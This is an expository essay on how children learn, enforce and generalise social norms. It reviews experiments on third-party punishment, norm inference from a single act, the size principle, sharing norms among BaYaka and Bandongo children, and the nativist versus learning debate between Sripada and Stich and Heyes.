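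Wanting to teach is a forward-looking motive, aimed at changing what the offender does next. *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children* contrasts such motives with retribution, which means punishing the offender for the wrong already done. Both seem to matter to children. In a study by Marshall, Crockett and colleagues, 26 percent of one group of children chose to punish a wrongdoer even though it meant losing the use of their own iPad. Some children would punish anyway, but children were more willing to do so when the wrongdoer would learn something from it, according to Neuroscience News' *Children More Willing to Punish if the Wrongdoer Is ‘Taught a Lesson’*.

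Securing better treatment for themselves seems to be a less important motive for children. McAuliffe and colleagues cite work by Lee, He and Warneken in which American children's punishment didn't depend on whether they expected to meet the offender again. That expectation should have mattered if the children were punishing to make sure the offender treated them well in future.

Sceptics have suggested that small children step in because they are impulsive, or because they want to avoid blame and protect their reputation in the group. Kim and colleagues cite a study that found no significant link between impulsivity and intervention in three-year-olds. They also recorded preschoolers' brain activity as the children looked at cartoons of one figure helping or harming another. Within about a third of a second, the brains of children who had protested in the live test differed from the others'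 in how they responded to harm as opposed to help. This fits a quick reaction to the wrong itself better than a calculation about reputation. However, only 15 of the children with usable recordings had protested, and a fast reaction doesn't rule out slower motives that follow.

Adults care about their audience when they punish. In a study cited by Arini, Wiggs and Kenward (2021), people spent more on punishing when they knew that others would hear of their decision. *Children’s Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026), a review, argues that such strategic motives appear only later in development, since young children punish even when they have nothing to gain and often when nobody's opinion of them is at stake.

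Enforcing norms might improve a child's standing even if the child isn't trying to improve it. Vaish and colleagues found that five-year-olds, though not four-year-olds, preferred characters who enforced norms to characters who let violations pass. When McAuliffe and colleagues asked children about a queue-jumper and a child who kept a football from the others, 96 percent of the answers favoured a witness who stepped in over one who did nothing. If enforcers regularly win approval, children may come to like enforcing without thinking about their reputation, and a test that only removes the audience wouldn't detect this. But *Cognitive and Affective Processes in Children’s Third-Party Punishment* reports that children didn't enjoy punishing much, or expect to.

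Children may also intervene out of concern for the victim. *Restorative Justice in Children* (Riedl, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) found that three-year-olds intervened as much for a victim as for themselves, and that they preferred to return things to their owner. But McAuliffe and colleagues cite a study in which American children chose to punish someone who had shared unfairly rather than compensate the victim. Perhaps children care more about compensation when there is a particular object to give back.

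Nobody in the block-sorting game was hurt or got less than their share, so sympathy for a victim or a preference for equal shares can't explain why the observers intervened. They may have wanted to teach the player or to see the rule upheld. Researchers could try to separate these motives by telling the observer that the player is about to leave and will never play again. A child who corrects others to teach them would then have little reason to speak up, while one who thinks the blocks have to be sorted by colour would still object.

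## How children turn what they see into a rule

In the block-sorting game, a man in a video told the children "This is how you play this game", so they knew from the start that there was a right way to play. Adults are rarely so explicit. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites research on family conversations in which parents seldom explained moral rules to young children, and when they did, mostly just said "no!" or "don't!". A child who sees a visitor take off her shoes at the door has even less information, and has to work out whether this is a rule, a habit or a whim, and if it is a rule, who else has to follow it.

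### One act by one adult

*Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) tested whether three-year-olds would infer a rule if nobody mentioned one. Each of the 64 children watched a man take some odd objects out of a box and do something with them. One task was much like daxing, with a suction head for pushing the block into the gutter, but the man didn't name the game or explain how to play it. After the child had a turn, the puppet Max came back and got the block into the gutter by lifting the board.

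The man always performed the same action, but his manner toward the children and the objects varied. For half of the children, he behaved like a teacher, calling the child by name and making eye contact. For the other half, he was a stranger working at a separate table who never looked at anyone. Some children saw him handle the objects as though he knew exactly what they were for. Others saw him come across the box by chance, say "Huh, what's that?" and apparently make up the action on the spot.

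Children objected to Max's way of doing things in an average of 2.5 of the four tasks when the man had seemed to know the objects, and in 1.1 when he had seemed to be improvising. It made no difference whether he had behaved like a teacher. Of the 16 children who had only watched a knowledgeable stranger at another table, 14 objected at least once, compared with 15 of the 16 whom he had addressed directly. Children generalised just as readily without signals such as eye contact and the use of their name, which counts against the claim in the theory of natural pedagogy that these signals lead children to treat what they see as general knowledge.

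When Schmidt and colleagues looked only at tasks in which the child had copied the man's whole action, children still objected more often after the confident demonstration (70 percent of the time) than after the improvised one (42 percent). Children had copied the man more fully when he seemed to know what he was doing, so without this check, they might have seemed to object more only because Max was doing something different from what they had just done themselves.

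These figures include orders, pointing at the suction head, and handing it to Max, as well as remarks like "It does not go like this!" Some children may therefore have been passing on what looked like a useful technique they had seen someone use. That is less likely in the block task, where Max's method also worked.

Even after the improvised demonstrations, children objected in roughly a quarter of the tasks. Max's obvious mistakes in the warm-up may have made the children more alert to errors. Schmidt and colleagues suggest another possibility, that young children are "promiscuous normativists" who assume an adult is following some established practice unless they learn otherwise. Keupp and colleagues later used this idea to explain why some children objected when a puppet left out a useless step.

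Schmidt and Tomasello, with Lucas Butler and Julia Heinz, found in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016) that three-year-olds inferred norms even when the adult had done nothing, in words or behaviour, to indicate one. The children also enforced these norms on others. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Children overeagerly seeking social rules* describes children as finding rules where adults see none. But they don't find rules everywhere. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, cite evidence that when a puppet does something differently from a person the children watched, they protest more if that person acted on purpose than if the act was unintentional.

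Children are just as quick to turn their own ideas into rules. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to think of a way to play with a toy with puppets present. A new puppet then played with it differently. Five-year-olds protested about as often when they had invented the game and played it alone as when they had worked it out with others. Three-year-olds protested too, though less. It didn't seem to matter whether the experimenter had asked for "a game with rules" or just a way to play.

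*Rethinking Norm Psychology* explains protest as a reaction to an unpleasant surprise. It objects that a child who has seen one person do something once has no evidence that the action is normal, let alone required. It proposes testing its own explanation by making the puppet's "right" and "wrong" moves equally familiar. The 2011 experiment is a partial test, because children in every group saw the same action the same number of times, and Max's alternative was equally new to all of them. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain why they objected twice as often after the confident demonstrations. But the experiment can't rule out that children also expected the action more strongly after seeing a confident adult do it, and so were more unpleasantly surprised when Max did something else.

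### From what a group does to what its members should do

When children see many people do the same thing, they have better evidence that it is normal, but they often also treat it as compulsory, which doesn't follow. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be* (2017), Roberts, Gelman and Ho showed children aged 4 to 13 and adults two invented groups of cartoon characters, the Hibbles and the Glerks. The groups differed in morally neutral ways, such as which berries they ate. Participants then saw a character who didn't fit its group, such as a Hibble eating the berries that Glerks usually ate.

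Children judged such characters negatively, though older children were less negative. In a summary of this research, Partington and colleagues report that most children between 3 and 12 say it is "not okay" for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries, and that younger children are especially likely to say so. Nobody had told the children that the berries were forbidden. They had an expectation about what Glerks eat, and they answered as if it were a rule about what Glerks should eat.

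How an adult describes a group affects how children judge members who don't fit in. A generic sentence, such as "Hibbles listen to this kind of music", describes a kind of person without saying how many of them do it. University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* reports that children were less negative about misfits when researchers had introduced the characters one by one, with sentences like "This one listens to this kind of music". These children were also more likely to say that characters could listen to whatever they wanted.

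Children outside the United States show this tendency too. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* reports it in mainland China, though with some differences. In *Children are little conformists by nature*, an article in the online magazine BOLD, Roberts argues that the tendency is beneficial because it holds groups together and carries their practices from one generation to the next. But it can also turn children against people who express themselves differently.

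When children say "not okay", they may not always mean that someone has broken a norm. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* reports tests of 747 children and adults, using invented animals as well as invented social groups. Children aged four to nine said it was wrong for an animal, too, to behave in a way unusual for its kind. People may think something is wrong with a dog that can't bark without thinking it has broken a rule. Some of the disapproval of the odd Hibble may likewise be a judgment that it isn't a proper Hibble.

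Tworek and Cimpian attribute the step from "is" to "ought" to the way people explain regularities. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most of us think first of a feature of roses, such as their beauty, rather than the historical accidents behind the custom. If roses are the right sort of flower, then giving them seems good and giving something else seems slightly wrong. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported this explanation. It would apply to animals as easily as to people, which is a point in its favour.

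Older children can learn how a group behaves without changing their views on what is right. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), children in middle childhood saw a slideshow about a neighbourhood where people behaved either considerately or inconsiderately. They quickly learned what behaviour to expect there, including kinds the slideshow hadn't shown, and adjusted their own behaviour while they were "in" the neighbourhood. But their views on how people ought to behave stayed the same. They already strongly favoured being considerate, so a considerate neighbourhood could hardly have strengthened their views, but an inconsiderate one could have weakened them and apparently didn't. Perhaps children most easily turn a group's habits into rules when they have no earlier opinion.

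### How children judge who a rule applies to

Children can tell from the wording of a remark whether it expresses one person's taste or what everyone does. Li and colleagues invited 104 American children aged three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party. The host gave each child a blue sticker and said "We are Duke!" to make them feel part of a group. At each shelf, the child first pointed out a favourite, such as a donut. Then someone on what looked like a video call picked a less appealing option, such as vegetables, and said either "For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack" or "For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack".

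Children gave up their favourite for the woman's choice 28 percent of the time after the first kind of remark and 19 percent after the second. She never said "must" or "should", so a plain description of what "we" do was enough to change some children's choice, though most kept the donut. The two remarks differed in several ways ("we" or "I", "always" or "today", "this kind of snack" or "this snack"), so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

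For half of the children, the person on the call was a six-year-old girl. They also conformed more when she said what "we always" do than when she said what she felt like doing, so deference to adults is unlikely to explain the difference. Children conformed somewhat more to the woman overall, but not significantly, and Li and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to settle this. When a puppet later ignored the speaker's choices, children protested only 6 percent of the time, so they may follow a convention without feeling a need to impose it on others.

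Children also take account of who belongs to their group. In a 2012 experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, three-year-olds corrected a puppet's game mistakes more often when the puppet belonged to their own group. But they held everyone to moral norms regardless of group, according to *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello, 2014). *Young Children Enforce Social Norms* (2012) suggests that children enforce norms because they increasingly identify with their group and want to preserve its ways.

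Children can also use agreement and disagreement to judge how widely a rule applies. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) retells the philosopher's comparison between learning norms and learning about the seasons. A child in Australia learns that July is in winter and may assume that this is true everywhere. Then the child hears people in films talk about July as summer. It makes more sense to conclude that both are right about where they live than that one side is wrong. In the same way, if everyone agrees that stealing is wrong, it is reasonable to think it is wrong everywhere, whereas disagreement about marrying cousins suggests that the rule depends on the place. Experiments in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) found that people use consensus in this way when they judge whether a claim is universally true.

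People's actions can also suggest a different rule from their reactions to those actions. In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014), children watched a group use a new apparatus that worked in two ways. The study varied which action the group performed and how its members reacted emotionally. As the title indicates, the group's actions influenced the children more than its reactions did. This is a little surprising because a frown should reveal a lot about a rule, but a child who only wants to operate an apparatus has good reason to focus on how people use it and ignore how they react.

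### Rules that children make up and pass on

An adult set the rules in most of these experiments, so children may see rules as something only adults can make. Göckeritz and colleagues gave groups of three five-year-olds a problem to solve without an adult. The children had to get marbles down a four-metre run of tubes and into a bucket. One child had to release the marbles at the top, another to put a hand through a hole in the middle to make a bridge, and the third to steer them out with a finger near the end. The more marbles the children collected, the more stickers and other prizes they won. The experimenter pretended not to know how the run worked, avoided words like "must", and left the room.

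The 54 children played seven rounds on each of two days. On the third day, Göckeritz and colleagues split up the groups and put each child with two newcomers, without telling the children which of them had played before. They recorded what the children said and distinguished remarks about the moment ("You must put the marble here") from generic ones ("Marbles always go here").

The children had developed their own norms for the game, and they used more generic and objective language when they explained these to the newcomers. Similarly, in an earlier study by Nobes, children aged five to seven who had worked out how to build a bridge together issued about twice as many "decrees", or non-negotiable statements of the rules, once novices joined them.

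The marble run is a practical task, though, so some of these remarks could be plain instructions. If nobody bridges the gap, the marbles fall into a box where the children can't reach them, so "you must put your hand there" is true in the same way as "you must turn the key to start the car". The change in wording for newcomers does suggest a norm, since the tubes worked the same way on all three days. But the children may have changed their wording simply because newcomers need general information, while a familiar partner only needs a reminder. The solitary games in Wolf and colleagues' study are clearer evidence that children hold others to rules they made up themselves.

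Köymen and colleagues found that three-year-olds, too, usually state rules to each other as facts, with sentences like "It goes here". A child who learns a rule this way never hears where it came from. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) shows how easily the reason for a rule can get lost. In one experiment, participants read that purple berries were unsafe for Hibbles, then summarised this as a Glerk parent would for a child. The next participants worked from those summaries, and so on for four "generations". The share of responses that gave Glerks a bare command such as "Don't eat the purple berries" rose from 9 percent in the first generation to 44 percent in the fourth, although the original warning was about Hibbles. Only 3 percent of fourth-generation responses gave the command that would have fitted that warning, which was not to give the berries to Hibbles.

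### Working out a rule from examples

Children usually hear about rules when someone breaks them, and any handful of violations fits more than one rule. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols and colleagues argue that learners can still choose sensibly between the possible rules. They apply the size principle, an idea from research on how children learn words. If several rules fit all the examples, the one that covers the fewest cases is the best supported, and each new example that fits it increases its advantage over the others.

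Suppose a nursery has twelve toys, four of them musical instruments. At rest time, a boy hears the teacher tell off three other children, one for playing with the drum, one for the bells and one for the whistle. The rule might be "no instruments at rest time", which a child can break in four ways, or "no toys at rest time", which a child can break in twelve.

If each way of breaking a rule is equally likely to come up, the probability of any particular violation is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the wide one. The probability of these three examples is then (1/4)³, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and (1/12)³, or 1/1,728, under the wide one, so they are 27 times as likely under the narrow rule. If all toys were forbidden, it would be quite a coincidence that only instruments had got anyone into trouble.

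In general, if the wide rule covers *W* cases, the narrow rule covers *N* of them, and all *n* examples fit both, the evidence favours the narrow rule by (*W*/*N*)ⁿ to 1. A boy who at first thought the two rules equally likely should now be about 96 percent sure of the narrow one. If he had thought the wide rule nine times as likely, perhaps because most rest-time rules he knows are strict, the odds for the narrow rule would be 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

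This only works if the examples are drawn from the things the rule forbids. Suppose instead that the boy loves music, so he picks up the drum, the bells and the whistle himself, and the teacher shakes her head each time. Both rules forbid all three, so she would have shaken her head under either one. The ratio is now 1 to 1, and he has learned nothing about the other eight toys. The same would be true if the instruments had been the only toys within the other children's reach. A learner therefore needs some idea of how the examples came about, which is often hard to know in everyday life.

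Nichols uses the principle to explain why most people take "don't break promises" to be about their own promises, and don't think it obliges them to prevent as many broken promises as possible. A person's own broken promises are a small part of all the broken promises in the world. If adults tell children off only for what they do themselves, and never for failing to stop others, children should infer the narrower rule. They could therefore learn the distinction without being taught it directly, although some philosophers and psychologists think such distinctions must be innate because nobody teaches them. May points out that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as an unpaid debt or a forgotten birthday. Children who hear complaints about those have evidence for wider rules and should infer them.

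May also thinks that examples of what adults forbid can't fully explain how children learn rules. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the exceptions. Children seem to learn about white lies partly by noticing that nobody gets punished for them and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

Learners must also decide about acts that no rule mentions. In Nichols and Gaus's *Unspoken Rules*, a learner can assume either that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed, or that whatever isn't allowed is forbidden. May reports Nichols's suggestion that people can learn which assumption to make from what their teachers mention. If a teacher lists only what children mustn't do on a trip, they can reasonably assume that everything else is allowed. If she lists only what they may touch in a museum, they should assume that touching anything else is forbidden. This could also help a guest who has never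 seen anyone eat with their hands at a wedding decide whether it is forbidden.

### Testing the size principle on children

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle with an island of about 100 Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. Participants watched a video that showed four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, each with the comment "This is against the rule." They then judged whether other islanders and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg were breaking the rule.

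Sometimes the four offenders came from a group that made up 20 percent of the island, and sometimes from one that made up 80 percent. If the rule covered everyone, it would be a striking coincidence for all four to come from the small group, but not for all four to come from the large one. By the formula, the evidence for a rule that covers only the offenders' group is 5⁴, or 625 to 1, when the group is small and only about 2.4 to 1 when it is large.

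The answers of 480 adults, some of whom saw islands with other proportions, moved in the right direction. The adults applied the rule to the other group 28 percent of the time when the offenders came from the small minority, and 48 percent when they came from the large majority. Among 120 children, the seven- and eight-year-olds also drew narrower rules when the offenders came from the minority. They applied the rule only to the offenders' group in a third of their usable answers when that group was the minority, and in 18 percent when it was the majority. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, including the Zorg, whichever group the offenders came from.

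The younger children seem to have had a strong expectation that rules apply to everyone, which four examples couldn't overcome. They weren't simply bad at statistical reasoning. Partington and colleagues cite work in which three- and four-year-olds saw someone pick blue flowers out of a box of mostly red circles and concluded that the person liked blue flowers, which takes the same sort of reasoning. When the researchers asked children to put the ribbon rule into words, even the younger ones took some account of the size of the group.

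Adults had a milder form of the same expectation. When the offenders came from the small minority, a learner with no initial preference between the two rules should almost never have extended the ban to the other group, yet more than a quarter of adults' answers did. Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason according to the size principle but start with a bias towards inclusive rules. However, a single bias doesn't fit their figures very well. If we treat the share of answers as a degree of belief, adults would have to start out favouring the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1 to explain their answers about the minority, but by only about 2 to 1 to explain their answers about the majority. Either people's starting biases differ greatly, or people respond to this kind of evidence much more weakly than the size principle predicts.

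The results still count against the popular view that people automatically assume a rule applies only within one group. Differences in design can explain why other experiments seem to conflict with these results. In the berry experiments, children thought Glerks shouldn't eat what Hibbles eat, but the experimenters had told them that the two groups did different things, which is direct evidence for two separate rules. In the game experiment, the three-year-olds belonged to one of the groups, and they enforced the rules mainly on that group. On the island, ribbons were equally common in both groups, and the only sign that the groups might have different rules was where the four offenders came from.

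### Why one act is not enough

On the island, participants knew there was a rule, and a voice pointed out violations. The three-year-olds who watched a man push a block with a suction head had neither kind of help. The size principle helps a learner choose between possible rules, but these children first had to decide whether there was a rule at all.

A child can't tell from a single act whether there is a right way to do something. Suppose there are ten things a person could do with the board, the block and the suction head. If one of them is the right way, and the child has no idea which, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it's the one the man shows her. If there is no right way and he does whatever occurs to him, the chance that he picks this action is also 1 in 10. So after seeing it, she knows what the right way is if there is one, but has no more reason than before to think there is one.

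The size principle doesn't explain why she applies the rule to Max either, because the smallest rule that fits the evidence would cover only this man on this one occasion. Partington and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a learner who started by treating every possible rule as equally likely would never generalise.

So children who infer a rule from one act must be relying on something besides the act. They may be relying on the man's manner, because someone who goes straight to one of ten possible actions, as if he had done it many times, is more likely to be following an established practice. This fits with children protesting more often after the confident demonstrations. But they also protested in a quarter of the tasks after he had visibly improvised, and those protests most likely came from an expectation they already had.

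Such an expectation could come from experience. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, found that adults settled on a narrow moral rule after a single example. To explain this, they suggest that people form an "overhypothesis", a general belief about what rules are like, from the rules they already know. A three-year-old has learned that spoons, toothbrushes and toilets each have a right way to use them, and that it is the same for everyone at home. She could reasonably expect the same of a suction head. If so, children who grow up among people with different rules should learn earlier to ask who a rule applies to.

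### Learning to share in the Congo Basin

Researchers can study such children in two villages on the Motaba River in the Republic of the Congo, where BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers live side by side with different rules about sharing. Among the BaYaka, anyone may ask for part of what someone else has, and the owner ought to give it. Bandongo families treat food and goods as their own, owe shares to particular relatives, and keep track of debts. Sharing between the two peoples follows further rules, often based on long-standing ties between particular families. For example, a BaYaka man who hunts with a Bandongo man's gun receives the animal's head, tail and guts, plus a gift agreed in advance.

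Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, expected children to learn the rules for sharing within their own group first, because dealings with the other group become common only in adolescence. They asked adults and children aged five and over to choose between keeping two sweets and giving one to an anonymous person, sometimes from their own group and sometimes from the other. They then estimated the age at which children's choices began to match adults'.

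Contrary to the prediction, the study found no sign that sharing within the group came first. The estimated ages were between eleven and a half and just over thirteen for every combination of group and recipient. Lew-Levy and colleagues conclude that children who regularly see the two peoples cooperate learn both sets of norms at similar ages, by middle childhood.

The game is weak evidence for any timetable, though. The plausible range for each of those ages ran from about 5 or 6 to 18 or more. The model's estimated starting rate of sharing was 42 percent, already close to the adult rates of between 36 and 45 percent, so it is hard to say when children reach the adult level. The researchers also doubt that giving sweets to an anonymous stranger reflects how people share in villages where everyone knows each other.

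They also interviewed 66 adults about how they had learned to share within their own group. Among the BaYaka, 77 percent described watching and imitating others, and 13 percent described being told what to do. Among the Bandongo, 63 percent described being told and 23 percent described watching. One Bandongo woman remembered cooking a meal and eating it all herself. Her father told her she ought to give some to others, even if only a little.

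Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from the rules themselves. If people share with everyone, in plain view, a child can pick up the rule by watching. A rule that depends on kinship, status and past debts is much harder to see. A Bandongo child may watch her mother give fish to one neighbour and not to another without knowing that the first is an in-law. Bandongo houses are also further apart and more private, so children see less of what other families do. The size principle also suggests that a rule of sharing with everyone is easier to learn. A child who sees food go to all sorts of people has evidence against every narrow rule, while one who sees it go to a few people can't tell which of their shared features matters.

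Adults' memories probably understate how much BaYaka children learn by taking part, perhaps because people remember being lectured more easily than doing chores. None of the adults mentioned being given sharing tasks as children, but the researchers saw children carrying plates of food to other households every evening.

BaYaka adults usually criticise a failure to share without singling out the person responsible. They blame poor sharing when hunters come home with nothing, condemn selfishness in public speeches, or act out someone's stinginess as a comedy for the whole camp. A child in the audience learns that people disapprove of the behaviour without being told off.

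## Whether children are born equipped for norms or learn them by general means

BaYaka and Bandongo children learn different rules about sharing, so children can't be born knowing the rules. Both sides of the dispute over where norms come from accept this, but they disagree about which abilities children use to learn the rules. Nativists think children are born with mental mechanisms specifically for norms. Their opponents think children learn norms with the same general abilities they use to learn which foods they like and how to tie a knot.

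### An inborn system for norms

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, a chapter first published in 2006, Sripada and Stich (2012) set out the version of the nativist view that most of its defenders still use. They propose that everyone is born with an acquisition mechanism, which learns norms, and an implementation mechanism, which stores and applies them.

Suppose a girl visits a house where people leave their shoes at the door. Her acquisition mechanism detects signs that this is a norm, infers what the norm requires, and passes this information to her implementation mechanism, which adds the norm to a "norm database". From then on, she wants to take her own shoes off, notices when a guest keeps his on, and feels an urge to tell him off. She can't switch the acquisition mechanism on or off, though it may slowly shut down after adolescence.

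Sripada and Stich doubt that the signs of a norm have to include punishment, because children learn some norms without ever seeing anyone break them. They leave open whether the database contains sentences like "Take your shoes off indoors" or examples of forbidden acts, such as stealing from a church collection plate. With stored examples, a child would judge new acts by how similar they are to those examples.

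The theory also includes motives, since a database alone would explain how a child knows a norm but not why she cares about it. According to Sripada and Stich, people follow norms partly for the norms' own sake, not only because they hope for approval or fear getting caught, and they want to punish violators for the same kind of reason.

### The argument for innateness

The argument for inborn mechanisms is that several facts about norms are hard to explain without them. Every known society has norms, including isolated groups of hunter-gatherers, and there is no sign that norms began in one place and spread. Norms also govern matters that affect survival and reproduction, such as food, sex and status.

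Children also learn norms early. They can tell norms from other social rules by the age of three to five, and three- and four-year-olds reason better about rules than about facts in similar tasks. In a comparison of 15 small-scale societies, much of the variation in adults' norms of fairness and cooperation was already present in nine-year-olds.

Children also seem to punish without being taught to. Adults tell them not to hit babies but seldom tell them to get angry at people who do, and children get angry anyway.

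Finally, people follow and enforce norms even when they have nothing to gain. They tip at highway restaurants to which they will never return. For firmer evidence, Sripada and Stich turn to a 2002 experiment by Fehr and Gächter, in which 240 people played a game in groups of four. Each player got 20 units of money and could keep them or invest them in a group project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four players, so the group received 1.6 units but the investor got back only 0.4. If everyone invested everything, each ended up with 32 units, but a player who kept all 20 while the others invested theirs ended up with 44 (20 plus 0.4 × 60).

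In one version, players could pay one unit to take three away from another player. Players were anonymous and the groups changed after every round, so a punisher couldn't expect better treatment later or build a reputation. Even so, 84 percent of the players punished at least once in six rounds, and 34 percent did so five times or more. This is good evidence that people will pay to punish without expecting a material return. But the players were adults, who had many years to learn this motive.

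### Heyes's replies

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes accepts most of these facts but denies that they are evidence of inborn mechanisms for norms.

All societies face similar problems of cooperation, and all people have the same general learning abilities, so different societies could have arrived at roughly similar solutions independently. That would be hard to believe if their rules were identical, but they aren't. Sripada and Stich themselves contrast the Semai of Malaysia, who forbid even insults, with the Yanomamö of South America, who admire displays of fighting bravado. The importance of an ability doesn't show that it is inborn either. Reading is important in most societies today, but people invented it too recently for evolution to have built a special mechanism for it.

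An early start would be evidence of innateness if children hadn't yet had the chance to learn. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this argument, known as the "poverty of the stimulus", about grammar. He reasoned that if children know more than they could have picked up from what they hear, they must have been born with the rest. Heyes thinks this form of argument is sound, but points out that Sripada and Stich never show that three-year-olds lack the relevant experience.

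The same goes for punishing. Adults teach a good deal without meaning to, through tone of voice and remarks about other people. When a father shouts at his son for hitting the baby, he demonstrates both the rule and anger at people who break it, and the boy's sister may learn both.

Learning can also produce a motive that feels like an end in itself. Heyes gives the example of Victorian children who had to stand up whenever an adult entered the room. At first a child stands because adults smile at her when she does. After enough repetitions, standing up in that situation becomes pleasant in itself, and she no longer needs the smile. Heyes adds that costly punishment by onlookers seems uncommon outside laboratory games, where an experimenter is always watching.

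These replies undermine the inference from the five facts, but they don't show that nativism is false, since inborn machinery would also produce norms that are universal and early. Heyes's evidence against nativism is that people confuse what is common with what is right, as children do when they disapprove of a Hibble who eats the wrong berries. Adults also mix the two. In one experiment, they saw examples of an imaginary hunting tool called a "stagnar" in different lengths and learned how good each was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar was a blend of the usual length and the best one. A mechanism built to pick out what people approve of shouldn't be so sensitive to what is merely frequent. A nativist could reply that this sensitivity is a useful shortcut, because most people obey most norms most of the time, so what is common is usually allowed.

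Brain studies provide further, less direct evidence. When people learn that others agree with their opinion of a face or a piece of music, their brains respond much as they do to food or money. But learning that others share your taste is different from learning what you ought to do. Heyes also accepts, in her later reply to commentators, that social and non-social learning can use the same computations in partly different brain areas.

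### Learning norms without a norm system

Heyes's own theory has two stages. In the first, small children rely on abilities they share with many other animals. They repeat what brings rewards, such as hugs and smiles, and they learn from what happens to others. A boy who watches another child hand over a toy and get a hug learns when to give, just as he learns to reach by watching someone reach for a toy and get it.

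This account explains early enforcement just as simply. A child who protests when Max tips up the board is reacting to an unpleasant surprise with words that she has found to work on people, and she needs no idea of a rule. Her reaction makes the familiar way of playing slightly more rewarding for everyone else, so it enforces that way of playing whether or not she means it to.

In the second stage, which becomes important in middle childhood, children begin to think about what other people expect, and to reason with ideas like "allowed" and "required". Heyes calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", a special-purpose way of thinking that each generation builds in its children, as schools build the ability to read. Her evidence is that it varies with what children hear. The more parents use words like "must" and "should", the more their children use them. Six-year-olds usually miss the moral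 of a story, but can find it if they explain the story to an adult. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, moral reasoning developed further when parents and friends drew out the child's opinion and checked that they had understood it.

Most of this evidence is correlational. Parents who often say "should" also pass on their genes, and a thoughtful teenager may draw better conversation out of adults. The story experiment is stronger evidence of causation, but it shows that explaining helps a six-year-old see the moral, which is far from showing that conversation creates the ability to think about norms.

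Another objection is that if thinking about norms has mattered for survival over many thousands of years, genes that made it easier to learn should have spread until children hardly needed to learn it. Heyes replies with research on fear. People notice snakes more readily than flowers, and this seems to be inherited, but once they are paying attention, they learn to fear either in the same way and lose the fear at the same rate. She concludes that evolution adjusts what we notice and want, but not how we learn. That may be true of fear, but extending it to reasoning about obligations is a large step.

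Monsó and Moore, in *Normative expectations in Human and Non-Human Animals*, raise a harder problem for Heyes. Someone who says "I do not like your behaviour" reports a feeling, while someone who says "Your behaviour is inappropriate" appeals to a standard that binds both speaker and listener. Children today can learn the second kind of sentence from adults, but someone had to invent it first. A nativist can say that people already had normative thoughts and found words for them. Heyes can't say this, so she has to explain how such language arose among people who didn't yet have the concepts.

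Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, agrees that her theory must explain much more about the role of language in children's development. She doubts that it also needs a theory of how language evolved. That seems right for language in general, but it doesn't answer the narrower question about words like "inappropriate".

Monsó and Moore also ask whether Heyes's first stage is too undemanding. Female fruit flies copy each other's choice of mates, and the preference spreads through the population as a local tradition. Heyes answers that norms require enforcement as well as copying, meaning that others' reactions keep the behaviour going. Vervet monkeys would qualify if newcomers adopted a group's food preferences because the group rewarded them for it or punished them for eating something else. The drawback of this answer is that an animal could have norms in Heyes's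 sense without any idea that anyone ought to do anything.

### How much correction children get

Heyes proposes to settle whether children's grasp of norms is inborn or learned by comparing what children can do with what they have had a chance to learn. If a child grasps norms after too little experience to have learned about them, the ability is probably inborn. If the child has had plenty of relevant experience, learning may explain the ability, but researchers still have to show that it does. They could check whether children who get more correction or explanation develop the ability faster, and make the same comparison between families, societies and species.

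Answering this question requires knowing how much correction children get. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards studied records of everyday misbehaviour in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and a class of toddlers in New York State. Sripada and Stich report her finding that the children frequently received repeated instructions, commands and threats. This is a problem for nativists, because children can also learn from each threat how people treat those who break rules. But "frequently" could mean five times a day or fifty, and the comparison needs a count of what a child has heard by the time she first corrects someone.

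Other observations suggest that much of this experience is easy to miss. Heyes cites ethnographic work in which people teach infants to share and help, and children practise both in play. She also cites a study in which American parents looked at picture books with their children. The parents mentioned fairness more often when explaining why one should help members of one's own group than when explaining why one should help outsiders. But parents seldom explain moral rules to young children, as Partington and colleagues noted, so children seem to have plenty of evidence that adults object to things and much less about why.

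The amount of explicit teaching also differs between communities. Bandongo elders mostly remember being told to share, while BaYaka elders mostly remember watching others share. If explicit teaching mattered a great deal, Bandongo children should reach adult patterns of sharing at a younger age than BaYaka children. Lew-Levy and colleagues' estimates of these ages were too imprecise to show whether they do. BaYaka children also see a lot of sharing, which may make up for the lack of instruction.

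### Shared intentionality

Some of the psychologists who ran the protest experiments hold a middle position, which Michael Tomasello has done most to develop. They think children are born ready for "shared intentionality", the ability and wish to do things with others as a "we", with common goals. A girl who lays the table with her father knows what they are doing together and what each of them is supposed to do. That makes it easy for her to think "this isn't how we do it" when he puts the forks in a cup.

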